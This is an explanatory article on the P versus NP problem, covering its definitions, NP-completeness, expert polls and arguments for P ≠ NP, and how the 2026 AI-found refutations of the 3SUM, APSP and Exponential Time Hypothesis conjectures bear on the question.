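# AI, mathematics and P versus NP: whether AI will settle the question, and what an answer would change for AI

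## What does P versus NP ask, and what answers are possible?

P versus NP is an unsolved problem in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It concerns yes-or-no questions that have, whenever the answer is yes, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The problem is whether a computer could also answer every such question quickly without being given the evidence. Scheduling an airline, assembling a huge jigsaw and decrypting a message are all problems of this kind. So is setting the weights of a neural network, an example from *P ?= NP* (2017), a survey by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a broad scientific audience. There are astronomically many possible settings, but running the network on a set of test images soon shows whether a particular one works.

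Stephen Cook introduced the problem on 4 May 1971, according to *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, an article by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. John Nash had come close to it in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, as had Kurt Gödel in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution, and Cook wrote the official description, *The P versus NP Problem* (2000). The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow ranked it first among the open problems of mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, could no longer hold that place because the AI company Anthropic had just proved it.

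### Checking and searching

Take four variables, a, b, c and d, each of which is either true or false, and put four conditions on them:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (a or not b or d) and (not a or not c or not d)

Cook uses this formula, with different letters, in the official description. Each bracket is a clause, which is true if at least one of its three terms is true. A setting of the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some setting satisfies a given formula. 3-SAT is the version in which every clause has three terms.

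Suppose a friend proposes making a and b true and c and d false. The first clause holds because a is true, the second because b is true, the third because a is true, and the fourth because c is false. This check looks at each clause once, and it stays quick as formulas grow. With 100 variables, there are only 1,293,600 different clauses with three distinct variables in each, and an ordinary computer can check them all in a fraction of a second.

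Without the friend, a person has to search through the possible settings, and four variables have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 of them. If every variable is false, the first clause fails. If only d is true, it fails again. If only c is true, all four clauses hold, so the search ends at the third attempt. This formula is easy because nine of the 16 settings satisfy it. Further clauses would rule out more settings, and if they ruled out all 16, a person checking one at a time would have to try every setting to find that out. Each additional variable doubles the number of settings.

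### Polynomial time, P and NP

The table compares two rates of growth on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. The 2ⁿ column corresponds to trying every setting of n variables, on the optimistic assumption that each setting takes only one step.

| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 millionths of a second | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
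| 50 | 125,000 | 125 millionths of a second | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with exhaustive search. In the same amount of time, a machine a thousand times faster could handle inputs ten times as long if the running time grows as n³, but only about ten more variables if it has to try all 2ⁿ assignments. There are faster methods than exhaustive search for 3-SAT, though none known runs in polynomial time. These methods improved again in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on such methods, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

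By Cook's definition, an algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed number k such that it stops within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A problem can be in P even if it has a huge number of possible solutions. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*, describes a teacher who must pair up 40 students so that every pair gets along. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair them, but Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time algorithm for the task in 1965.

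Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "fast". Cook concedes that no computer could ever execute a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps, even for n = 10. Aaronson notes that an exponential algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would be preferable to a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps at any practical input length. The definition has empirical support, because most problems in P that people care about turn out to have algorithms taking around n, n² or n³ steps. It also has a mathematical justification, because running one polynomial-time algorithm on the output of another still takes polynomial time overall, on any ordinary computer.

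NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checking procedure and a number k such that the answer for an input of length n is yes if and only if some piece of evidence no longer than nᵏ passes the check. For 3-SAT, the evidence is a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula. The definition doesn't require such evidence for no answers, and nobody knows a form of it that would work for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition that used imaginary machines able to follow many paths at once.

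Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean P = NP.

People usually want a solution as well as a yes-or-no answer, and a fast program for the yes-or-no version could be used to find one quickly. In the formula above, we first set a to true and run the program to check whether what remains is satisfiable. It returns yes, so we keep a true. We then do the same for b and c, and it returns yes both times. When we set d to true, it returns no because the fourth clause now fails, so d must be false. We now have a complete solution after four runs, and a formula with n variables would take n runs.

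### Why one problem can stand for all

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Fortnow's December 2026 post gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other, a problem computer scientists call Clique. 3-SAT translates into Clique, even though Clique looks nothing like logic. The translation creates one person for each of the twelve terms in the formula above, and makes two people friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. Any four mutual friends must come from four different clauses, and since no two of them conflict, one setting makes all four terms true and satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying setting makes at least one term true in each clause, and choosing one true term from each gives four mutual friends. For the setting the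 friend proposed earlier, they are the a of the first clause, the b of the second, the a of the third and the "not c" of the fourth. So anyone with a fast program for Clique would also have one for 3-SAT.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. It is not obvious that such problems exist, but in the early 1970s Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that 3-SAT is one, a result known as the Cook–Levin theorem.

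Aaronson sets out the proof in three steps. Every problem in NP has a checking program, so the first step treats all these problems as one question: given a program, an input and a time limit, is there evidence that would make the program accept within the limit? The second step turns the program's run into a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that carries bits from the inputs to one output. A run of polynomially many steps needs only polynomially many gates. The third step gives each gate its own variable and adds clauses that all hold only if the variable matches what the gate would compute. For an AND gate with inputs u and v and output g, the clauses are (not u or not v or g), (u or not g) and (v or not g); repeating a term gives the two shorter clauses three terms each. A last clause requires the circuit's output to be true. Some setting of the variables satisfies the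 finished formula exactly when acceptable evidence exists.

Suppose someone found an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in n³ steps. An airline could then plan its timetable by translating the timetable problem into a formula and running the algorithm on it. If a problem of length n became a formula of length n², the run would take (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, which is slower but still polynomial. The same method works for every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would prove that P = NP. It also follows that if one NP-complete problem has no such algorithm, none of them does. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 20 other well-known problems are NP-complete, and Fortnow now puts the number in the tens of thousands.

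Some problems in NP seem to lie outside this group. Cook thinks a yes-or-no form of factoring large integers is unlikely to be either in P or NP-complete. A fast factoring algorithm would therefore not settle P versus NP, though it would break the widely used RSA encryption scheme.

### The worst case, and circuits

The definition of P counts steps in the worst case, on the hardest input of each length. A program that quickly solved every formula anyone had ever met, but took exponential time on a few contrived ones, would not put 3-SAT in P. Such programs are common. SAT solvers, which don't guarantee speed on all inputs, could often settle competition formulas with a million variables when Fortnow surveyed the field in 2009. This is compatible with P ≠ NP, which means that for every program and every polynomial, there is some formula on which the program either gives a wrong answer or takes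 more steps than the polynomial allows. Cook notes that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on "most" inputs.

Much of the research on P ≠ NP concerns circuits instead of programs. A circuit with four NOT gates, eight ORs and three ANDs, each taking at most two inputs, can check a proposed setting of the four-variable formula. A circuit that solved 3-SAT would have the harder task of taking the formula itself as input, written in bits, and determining whether any setting satisfies it. Since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, solving 3-SAT in general takes a family of circuits, one for each input length.

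A single program must work for inputs of every length, whereas a family of circuits has a separate circuit for each input length. Those circuits can use different methods, and there need not be an efficient way to work out the design of each one. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into a family of polynomial-size circuits, but small circuits might exist for 3-SAT even if no polynomial-time program did. A lower bound is a proof that a task needs at least a certain number of steps or gates. A proof that circuits for 3-SAT must outgrow every polynomial would establish P ≠ NP, and would also rule out efficient solutions tailored to each input length. Nobody knows how to derive this circuit lower bound from P ≠ NP.

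### The possible outcomes

The prize question has two answers, but they could arrive in forms with very different consequences:

- P = NP, with a usable algorithm. Cook estimates that a method solving 3-SAT in n² steps could factor 200-digit numbers in a few minutes.
- P = NP, with an impractical algorithm. The power of n might be something like 100, or the steps might carry a constant multiplier so large that no computer would finish even a small case.
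- P = NP, by a proof that exhibits no algorithm. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theory of graphs already contains proofs that fast algorithms exist for certain problems, without the data one would need to write them down. How likely such a proof is to lead to a usable method is a separate question.
- P ≠ NP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of 3-SAT or of any other NP-complete problem, though Fortnow points out that SAT solvers and neural networks might still do well on the cases people care about.
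- A proof that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot decide the matter, so that neither P = NP nor P ≠ NP has a proof from them.

Even if the usual axioms of set theory could not settle P versus NP, the question would still have an answer, because a polynomial-time program for 3-SAT either exists or does not. Aaronson, in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, accepts that those axioms might fail to decide it but considers this rather unlikely. His survey sorts the known undecidable statements into five kinds, including statements about uncountable sets and statements that only weak systems of axioms fail to settle. If P versus NP were undecidable, it would be the first case to fit none of the five. The usual techniques for proving undecidability would not be enough to show this. Ben-David and Halevi proved that if those techniques could show that the axioms of ordinary arithmetic cannot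 settle P ≠ NP, then NP-complete problems would have algorithms only barely slower than polynomial at infinitely many input lengths, which is almost P = NP.

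## Why do most experts expect that P does not equal NP?

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has polled complexity theorists three times, and most respondents chose P ≠ NP each time. For the first poll, reported in Gasarch's *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), he gathered 100 answers over six months by posting to newsgroups and emailing theorists whose addresses he had. For the second, reported in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012), he used email and his blog. For the third, reported in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019), he put an open link in a column and in a blog post, *Soliciting answers for THIRD survey about P vs NP* (2018).

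| Poll | Answers | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 (61%) | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 (83%) | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 (88%) | 15 | 88% |

The rise from 61% to 88% came mainly from fewer people declining to choose, rather than from growing conviction, as the last column hardly changes. In 2002, 22 respondents gave no opinion. In 2019, Gasarch used an online form with boxes for yes and no, and everyone ticked one of them.

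None of the three polls is a random sample, and nobody knows how the people who ignored the link would have answered. Some respondents were not specialists. Two people in 2019 said both that P = NP and that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, which is a contradiction, since any polynomial-time program can be converted into such circuits. Gasarch also reported that 99% of the respondents he knew had thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, compared with 87% of the rest. He does not say how many people were in the first group, but his percentages are consistent only if there were about a dozen, which is too few for 99% to be an exact share. The 2012 poll gives firmer numbers for experts. Of 21 respondents who had won a major prize or belonged to a US national academy, 17 chose P ≠ NP, two chose P = NP and two did not know.

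So only a minority of respondents believe that P = NP, among the most distinguished as well as the others. The majority could still be wrong, and the polls are only as reliable as the reasons behind the answers. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edited the columns, introduced the 2012 poll with four things that most theorists had believed earlier in his career, three of which turned out to be false. For example, hardly anyone thought that a computer questioning an all-powerful but untrustworthy partner could verify every answer that a machine can compute with a polynomial amount of memory, until Adi Shamir proved that it could.

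### Half a century of failed searches

Richard Karp, who found the early list of NP-complete problems, told Gasarch in 2002 that he believed P ≠ NP, but that his only supporting argument was the failure of every effort to find a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Aaronson, in *Reasons to believe* (2006), adds the experience of the computer industry. Programmers had fast practical methods for linear programming (finding the best plan under simple numerical limits) and for recognising prime numbers long before anyone proved that these problems were in P. They have wanted fast methods for NP-complete problems just as badly, but have found only methods that work on some inputs and stall on others.

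Completeness makes this record more impressive. As the quantum computing researcher Aram Harrow points out in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* (Lipton, 2014), thousands of people in unrelated fields were all trying to put 3-SAT into P before the 1970s without knowing it. The known fast algorithms each exploit some special structure in their own problem, but because SAT is complete, a fast algorithm for it would have to cope with formulas that encode timetables, ciphers, proofs and anything else a program can check. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), finds this more compelling than the failed attempts. He notes that three related hardness conjectures, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, had no equivalent of the Cook–Levin theorem to support them.

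The tens of thousands of NP-complete problems are one problem in many notations, though, so they should not count as separate tests. The number of different ideas people have tried matters more, and Harrow suspects that it is small. He traces most known fast algorithms to two kinds of structure. Some problems have no dead ends, so a program can keep making the best immediate improvement. Others break up like a tree into smaller problems of the same type. Perhaps these are nearly all the useful ideas there are, or perhaps researchers keep finding them because they all studied the same mathematics. Moshe Vardi, a logician at Rice University who once bet on P = NP as a "protest vote", takes the second view in the 2012 poll, saying that the space of algorithms is very large and that researchers have barely begun to explore it.

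Aaronson argues that the failure to prove P ≠ NP should not count equally as evidence for P = NP, because the two tasks are not equally hard. To prove P = NP, it would be enough to produce one algorithm and show that it works, whereas a proof of P ≠ NP must rule out every possible algorithm, and researchers already know of specific obstacles to doing so. The lack of a proof is therefore unsurprising even if P ≠ NP. Some who believe P ≠ NP seem to share this view. In 2019 Gasarch asked respondents who had chosen P ≠ NP to imagine hearing that someone had settled the question, without hearing which way. Of the 89 who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch said that he would too, because an algorithm could turn up suddenly while a proof of P ≠ NP seems far away.

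Fifty years of failed searches are stronger evidence against a usable algorithm than against an impractical one. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a usable algorithm existing were even at the start, and that the searches had a nine in ten chance of finding one if it existed. Finding nothing then moves the odds to ten to one against. But suppose the only polynomial-time algorithm takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Few people have ever looked for such an algorithm, so they would almost certainly have missed it, and the failed searches barely change the odds that it exists.

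### Thresholds that meet and never cross

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), Aaronson replaced his 2006 list of reasons with a single main argument. He treats P ≠ NP as a scientific hypothesis that has survived tests it could easily have failed, and puts its probability nearer 99% than 50%. The tests come from problems in which a program only has to find a solution within some distance of perfect.

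3-SAT is an example. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways to set them, so setting every variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. A program can guarantee that fraction by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher average number of satisfied clauses over all settings of the remaining variables. In the four-clause formula of the previous section, the average starts at 3.5 clauses. Making a true keeps it at 3.5, making b true raises it to 3.75, and making c false raises it to 4, so every clause holds whatever d is.

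The method easily guarantees seven-eighths, or 87.5%, but on large formulas it may do no better. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that P = NP if any polynomial-time algorithm can always beat that figure by a fixed margin, even if it only has to handle formulas that can be satisfied completely. Computer scientists call such a task NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed 87.6% would therefore be enough to win the million-dollar prize.

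Aaronson's example is Set Cover. A town wants to build as few fire stations as possible while keeping each of its n houses close to one. The obvious approach is to keep choosing the site that is close to the most houses not yet covered. In 1979 Vašek Chvátal showed that this uses at most about ln n times the minimum number of stations, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 houses, that is a factor of about seven. Other researchers later proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of ln n below one, such as 0.9 ln n, is NP-hard. The two results meet at ln n, a boundary Aaronson describes as an "invisible electric fence", even though their proofs have nothing in common. If either result had been slightly stronger, the two together would have proved P = NP.

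If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can cross these thresholds, which would explain why none has been found that does. If P = NP, such algorithms exist beyond every one of them, and it is puzzling that the known ones so often stop exactly where the hardness proofs begin. The argument therefore rests on more than the failure to find algorithms. Gasarch made a similar comparison on the blog Computational Complexity (2014). He wrote that P ≠ NP has great power to explain other results, while the belief that factoring is outside P has almost none and rests mainly on the difficulty of finding an algorithm.

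The best guarantee from a known algorithm does not always match the point where NP-hardness has been proved. Lipton cited the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known algorithm guarantees 87.856% of the best possible number, but in 2014 researchers could prove NP-hardness only above about 94.1%. Researchers had used the Unique Games Conjecture to predict that the hardness starts at 87.856%, and in October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture, which closed the gap. An algorithm with a guarantee inside that gap would have refuted the conjecture or proved P = NP, so this case tested the pattern that known algorithms stop where NP-hardness begins, and the result fit the pattern.

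One can accept the pattern and still doubt that P ≠ NP. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who firmly believes P ≠ NP, explained how in a comment on Lipton's post, to test his own view. The fence might be real but surround only the familiar kinds of polynomial-time algorithm, and an unfamiliar kind beyond it might solve NP-complete problems. Gowers did not find this persuasive, and thought that someone who began undecided should end up about 99.9% confident that P ≠ NP. But this kind of pattern can mislead about where the limit lies. In his 2014 post, Aaronson also took near misses in running times as strong evidence that 3-SAT needs exponential time, a claim that OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 disproved.

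### If finding were as easy as checking

Some experts also argue from what the world would be like if P = NP. In such a world, Aaronson wrote in his 2006 list, "Everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow a proof would be Gauss. He asked why evolution had not already taken advantage of this if nature allowed it. Richard Lipton of Georgia Tech, in *why believe that pnp is impossible* (2009), lists "too good to be true" first among the reasons he has heard people give. Writing on Computational Complexity in December 2026, Fortnow compared the problem to finding a needle in a haystack. He cannot believe that any algorithm quickly finds a solution in a mostly unstructured space, though he adds that this is not a proof.

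The comparison with Mozart is loose, because the argument covers only work that a computer can check quickly. When a reader objected, Aaronson conceded that Mozart was a harder case to make than Gauss. Another reader raised the more serious objection that P = NP would create the strange world only if the algorithm were fast enough to use. The argument therefore fits P = NP with an enormous exponent in the algorithm's running time just as well as it fits P ≠ NP. Aaronson agreed that this was true of four of his ten arguments, including the ones about Mozart and the computer industry.

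His argument from multiple surprises is stronger in this respect. P = NP would imply many other results, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. For example, factoring would be in P, which would not surprise everyone, since 38 of the 108 people who answered that question in the 2019 poll thought it was true. A stranger consequence is that every unsatisfiable formula would have short evidence of being unsatisfiable, because anyone could check the answer by rerunning the fast algorithm. However, these consequences are not independent, so it would be wrong to multiply their probabilities.

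Gowers found a more concrete argument most convincing. Repeatedly applying a few simple operations to a string of bits soon scrambles it so that it looks completely random. If P = NP, then for every scrambler of this kind that anyone could design, there would be a polynomial-time method for working backwards from the result to a starting string. P ≠ NP if no such method exists for even one scrambler. Cryptographers have designed many that nobody can reverse, but this evidence too comes from failed attempts, specifically attempts to find practical methods.

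### A five-page proof that mathematicians missed

A recent AI proof has prompted a new version of the argument from finding and checking. An internal OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. Number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. The proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford cut it to five. On 18 October 2026, Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, wrote on X that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the remark in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026).

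Whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols is a question in NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed proof. A proof that experts can read in hours but could not find in decades is an example of checking being easier than finding.

However, it is weak evidence about P versus NP. P ≠ NP is a claim about how running time grows over infinitely many inputs, and one theorem is one input. For any finite list of theorems with known proofs, a fast program can simply store the proofs and print them. The mathematicians also followed the ideas that looked promising to them, which was not the best possible search, so their failure may show only that they looked in the wrong places. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, made this point when he said that what mathematicians call obvious is always relative, and that many open problems had turned out to be obvious to AI.

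The speed of the AI system also counts against Lichtman's reading. In the batch of results that OpenAI released that month, its model had used an average of about three hours of computing on each of roughly 4,000 open problems. A five-page text has around 15,000 characters, and the number of possible texts of that length has more than 20,000 digits, so the model clearly did not find the proof by trying them all. The proof was hard for people to find, but finding it did not require exhaustive search. This is not evidence for P = NP either, because the model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it attempted and is not guaranteed to find a short proof whenever one exists.

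### The dissenters

Donald Knuth, the author of *The Art of Computer Programming*, is the best-known computer scientist to expect P = NP. In the 2002 poll he predicted that someone will prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT must exist, because there are only finitely many obstructions to one, but that nobody will ever learn the algorithm's running time. He called this the worst case. In the 2019 poll he complained that people confuse the existence of an algorithm with knowing one. His example was Robertson and Seymour's graph algorithms, most of which nobody can write down.

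Knuth's view accounts for the main evidence on the other side, fifty years of failed searches, since people would not find an algorithm that is beyond human reach. But any number of further failures would fit equally well, which makes the view hard to test. The graph algorithms also follow from a specific and very deep theorem, and Knuth did not say what could take that theorem's place for SAT. Gasarch adds on Computational Complexity (2018) that an old result of Levin's complicates the view, because it already lets us write a program that would run in polynomial time if P = NP and would go wrong on only finitely many formulas.

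Others have also leaned toward P = NP, with less confidence. The mathematician Béla Bollobás told Gasarch in 2002 that he was on the "loony fringe" because he thought, not too strongly, that P = NP. He and a colleague had once worked on the problem and had dinner to celebrate before they found a fatal mistake.

Lipton thinks his colleagues are too sure that P does not equal NP, though he does not predict that the two are equal. In his 2014 post, written with Ken Regan, he recalls famous guesses that were badly wrong. Karol Borsuk asked whether every d-dimensional body can be cut into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians proved important special cases for 60 years, until Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that the number of pieces needed can grow exponentially in the square root of d. Lipton himself tried to prove that a very restricted type of program cannot take a majority vote,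 but David Barrington then proved that such programs can do that and much more. In an older case, a formula of Gauss's overestimated the number of primes below x for every reasonable x that anyone tried. People believed for over a century that it always would, until John Littlewood proved that the error changes sign infinitely often.

Gowers answered that the evidence about primes had been only numerical, whereas the case for P ≠ NP rests on a large structure of connected results. Kalai, who had helped disprove Borsuk's conjecture, replied that no surprise in mathematics had been even a tenth as big as P = NP would be. Gowers noted that this reply is circular, because the dispute is about how surprised people ought to be by P = NP.

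Lipton argues more convincingly that hardly anyone now tries to prove P = NP, and funders do not support it, because everyone "knows" it would be a waste of time. The absence of an algorithm then becomes weaker evidence against P = NP with each year in which few people look for one. Amateurs do keep looking. Ken Regan (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counted 62 claimed proofs of P = NP and 49 of P ≠ NP on a list of 116 attempts, and suggested that people find it easier to imagine discovering one algorithm than ruling out infinitely many. Hemaspaandra remembers advice from his student days, probably from John Hopcroft, that a researcher who spends the week trying to prove P ≠ NP should spend Friday afternoon trying to prove the opposite.

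Lipton also stresses that either answer might matter little in practice. If 3-SAT needed n^(log₂ n) steps, P ≠ NP would be true, yet a machine doing a billion steps a second would finish the case n = 100 in under six hours. P = NP might also be true only because of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Boaz Barak of Harvard, in Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013), considers such an algorithm extremely unlikely, and Aaronson thinks it would be unnatural for P to split into a familiar part with small exponents and a remote part that contains every NP-complete problem. The small exponents of most known algorithms support their view, but researchers were mostly looking for algorithms they could run.

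## Did the hardness conjectures refuted in 2026 weaken that expectation?

In October 2026, AI systems refuted three conjectures that computer scientists had believed, like P ≠ NP, largely because decades of searching had produced no faster algorithms. Two concerned problems already known to be in P, and the third, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), concerned 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. The refutations don't imply that P = NP, but they bear on how far to trust a long record of unsuccessful searches.

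### Three conjectured limits

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n integers add up to 0. In the list −7, −3, 2, 5, 8, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. Testing every triple takes about n³ steps, but the method taught in algorithms courses takes about n². It sorts the list and then, for each number, searches inwards from both ends for a pair that cancels it. The 3SUM conjecture was that no algorithm could bring the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, however small.

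All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network whose links have lengths. The textbook method keeps a table of the best distances found so far and checks, for every pair of points and every third point, whether going through the third point is shorter. This takes about n³ steps for n points, or about a billion steps for 1,000 points. The APSP conjecture held that no algorithm could lower the exponent 3 by any fixed amount.

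Researchers had tried hard to beat both methods. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that they had sped up 3SUM only by factors that grow like powers of log n. For APSP, a long series of papers had sped it up only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. William Gasarch, writing on Computational Complexity, counts around 15 to 20 problems equivalent to each, so work on any of those also tested the corresponding conjecture.

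In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Exhaustive search takes about 2ⁿ steps, which corresponds to c = 1. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, John D. Cook (2026) describes a 1985 method by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). Later methods lowered the constant further, but ETH held that no algorithms could bring it arbitrarily close to 0.

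ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(√n) steps would refute ETH without showing that P = NP, because 2^(√n) is far from polynomial. Researchers liked ETH because it gave them more precise conclusions. For example, it implied that the mutual-friends problem, Clique, takes exponential time in the number of people.

### How 3SUM and shortest paths fell

The new algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the method. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

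The savings are tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% less than n², even ignoring the extra work the new method does at each stage. The saving would reach a factor of two only for a list of around 10^376 numbers or, for shortest paths, a network of around 10^602 points.

The algorithm uses reductions that earlier researchers had designed as evidence of hardness. These reductions translate 3SUM and APSP into a question about triangles in a sparse network, so a fast method for the triangle question would give fast methods for both problems. Claude found such a method, although most researchers had taken the reductions as a sign that the triangle question was hard.

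In matrix terms, the triangle question involves multiplying a table of N rows and D columns by a table of D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The full product has N² entries, but only about N²/√D of them are needed. Computing each of these separately takes D steps, or N²√D in total. Fast matrix multiplication computes the full product in slightly more than N² steps, most of which are spent on unneeded entries. Claude's algorithm starts from a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and omits the operations that affect only unneeded entries. It takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than one per entry of the full product.

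Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other multiplication identities and failed. The identity that works is an old one by Arnold Schönhage. Two leading experts had therefore been close to a refutation without being able to tell, which is a reason to put less weight on failed searches in general.

A running time of n² had also seemed a natural barrier. On the networks that the reductions produce, the older matrix methods would need n² steps even if matrix multiplication were as fast as possible, and listing the triangles takes n² steps too. The agreement between these two methods turned out not to be evidence of a real barrier. The thresholds that Aaronson calls an electric fence are better evidence, because there the best algorithm reaches the point beyond which doing better has been proved NP-hard, rather than just matching another algorithm's running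 time.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. Lance Fortnow gives the bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O allows for a constant multiplier. It works for clauses of three terms or of any other fixed length. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards 0, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above 0. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. The result also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method when clauses are long. A version for clauses of unlimited length remains open.

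Both companies' algorithms count the satisfying settings of a formula. Each clause has a table with a 1 for each setting that satisfies the clause and a 0 for each setting that doesn't. For any setting of all the variables, the product of the tables' entries is 1 if every clause holds and 0 otherwise. The sum of these products over all settings is the number of solutions. For the four-clause formula in the first section, the sum has 16 terms, nine of which are 1.

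The problem can be rearranged with algebra once it is written as a sum of products. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm does this. The algorithm gathers the tables into K groups, and every two groups share a string of bits on which they must agree. If each pair has N possible strings, three groups give three pairs and N³ terms to add. The same sum arises in multiplying three matrices, and fast matrix multiplication already evaluates it in fewer than N³ steps by adding and subtracting combinations of entries so that the unwanted terms cancel.

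With four groups there are six pairs and N⁶ terms. Both established kinds of method need at least N⁴ steps, while one round of the new construction needs about N^3.93. The construction replaces the string-agreement condition with a sum of simpler conditions, some with a minus sign, and evaluates each in the order that takes the fewest steps.

That is a small gain, but the algorithm merges groups and repeats the procedure on the result. Each extra round squares the number of groups, K, and divides the exponent by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which gives the √log n in the bound. The log log n comes from a preliminary step called sparsification, which replaces a formula that has too many clauses with many formulas that each have few clauses.

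Complexity theorists soon had simpler proofs. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions.

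### The sizes at which the new bound helps

The table shows the factor that multiplies n in the exponent, log log n / √log n, on the generous assumption that the hidden constant is 1. Logarithms are base 2. The factor is 1 for exhaustive search and 0.69 for the 1985 method.

| Variables n | log n | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 0.90 |
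| 2^64 (about 10^19) | 64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 (about 10^77) | 256 | 0.50 |
| 2^4096 | 4,096 | 0.19 |

With a million variables, the number of steps has about 301,000 digits for exhaustive search, about 291,000 under the new bound, and about 209,000 for the 1985 method. The new bound is lower than the 1985 method's only above about 2^86 variables, and no computer could store a formula with that many variables.

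The actual constants are much worse than 1. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note published on 27 October, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound does an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only above 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and lowers this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with a series of improvements.

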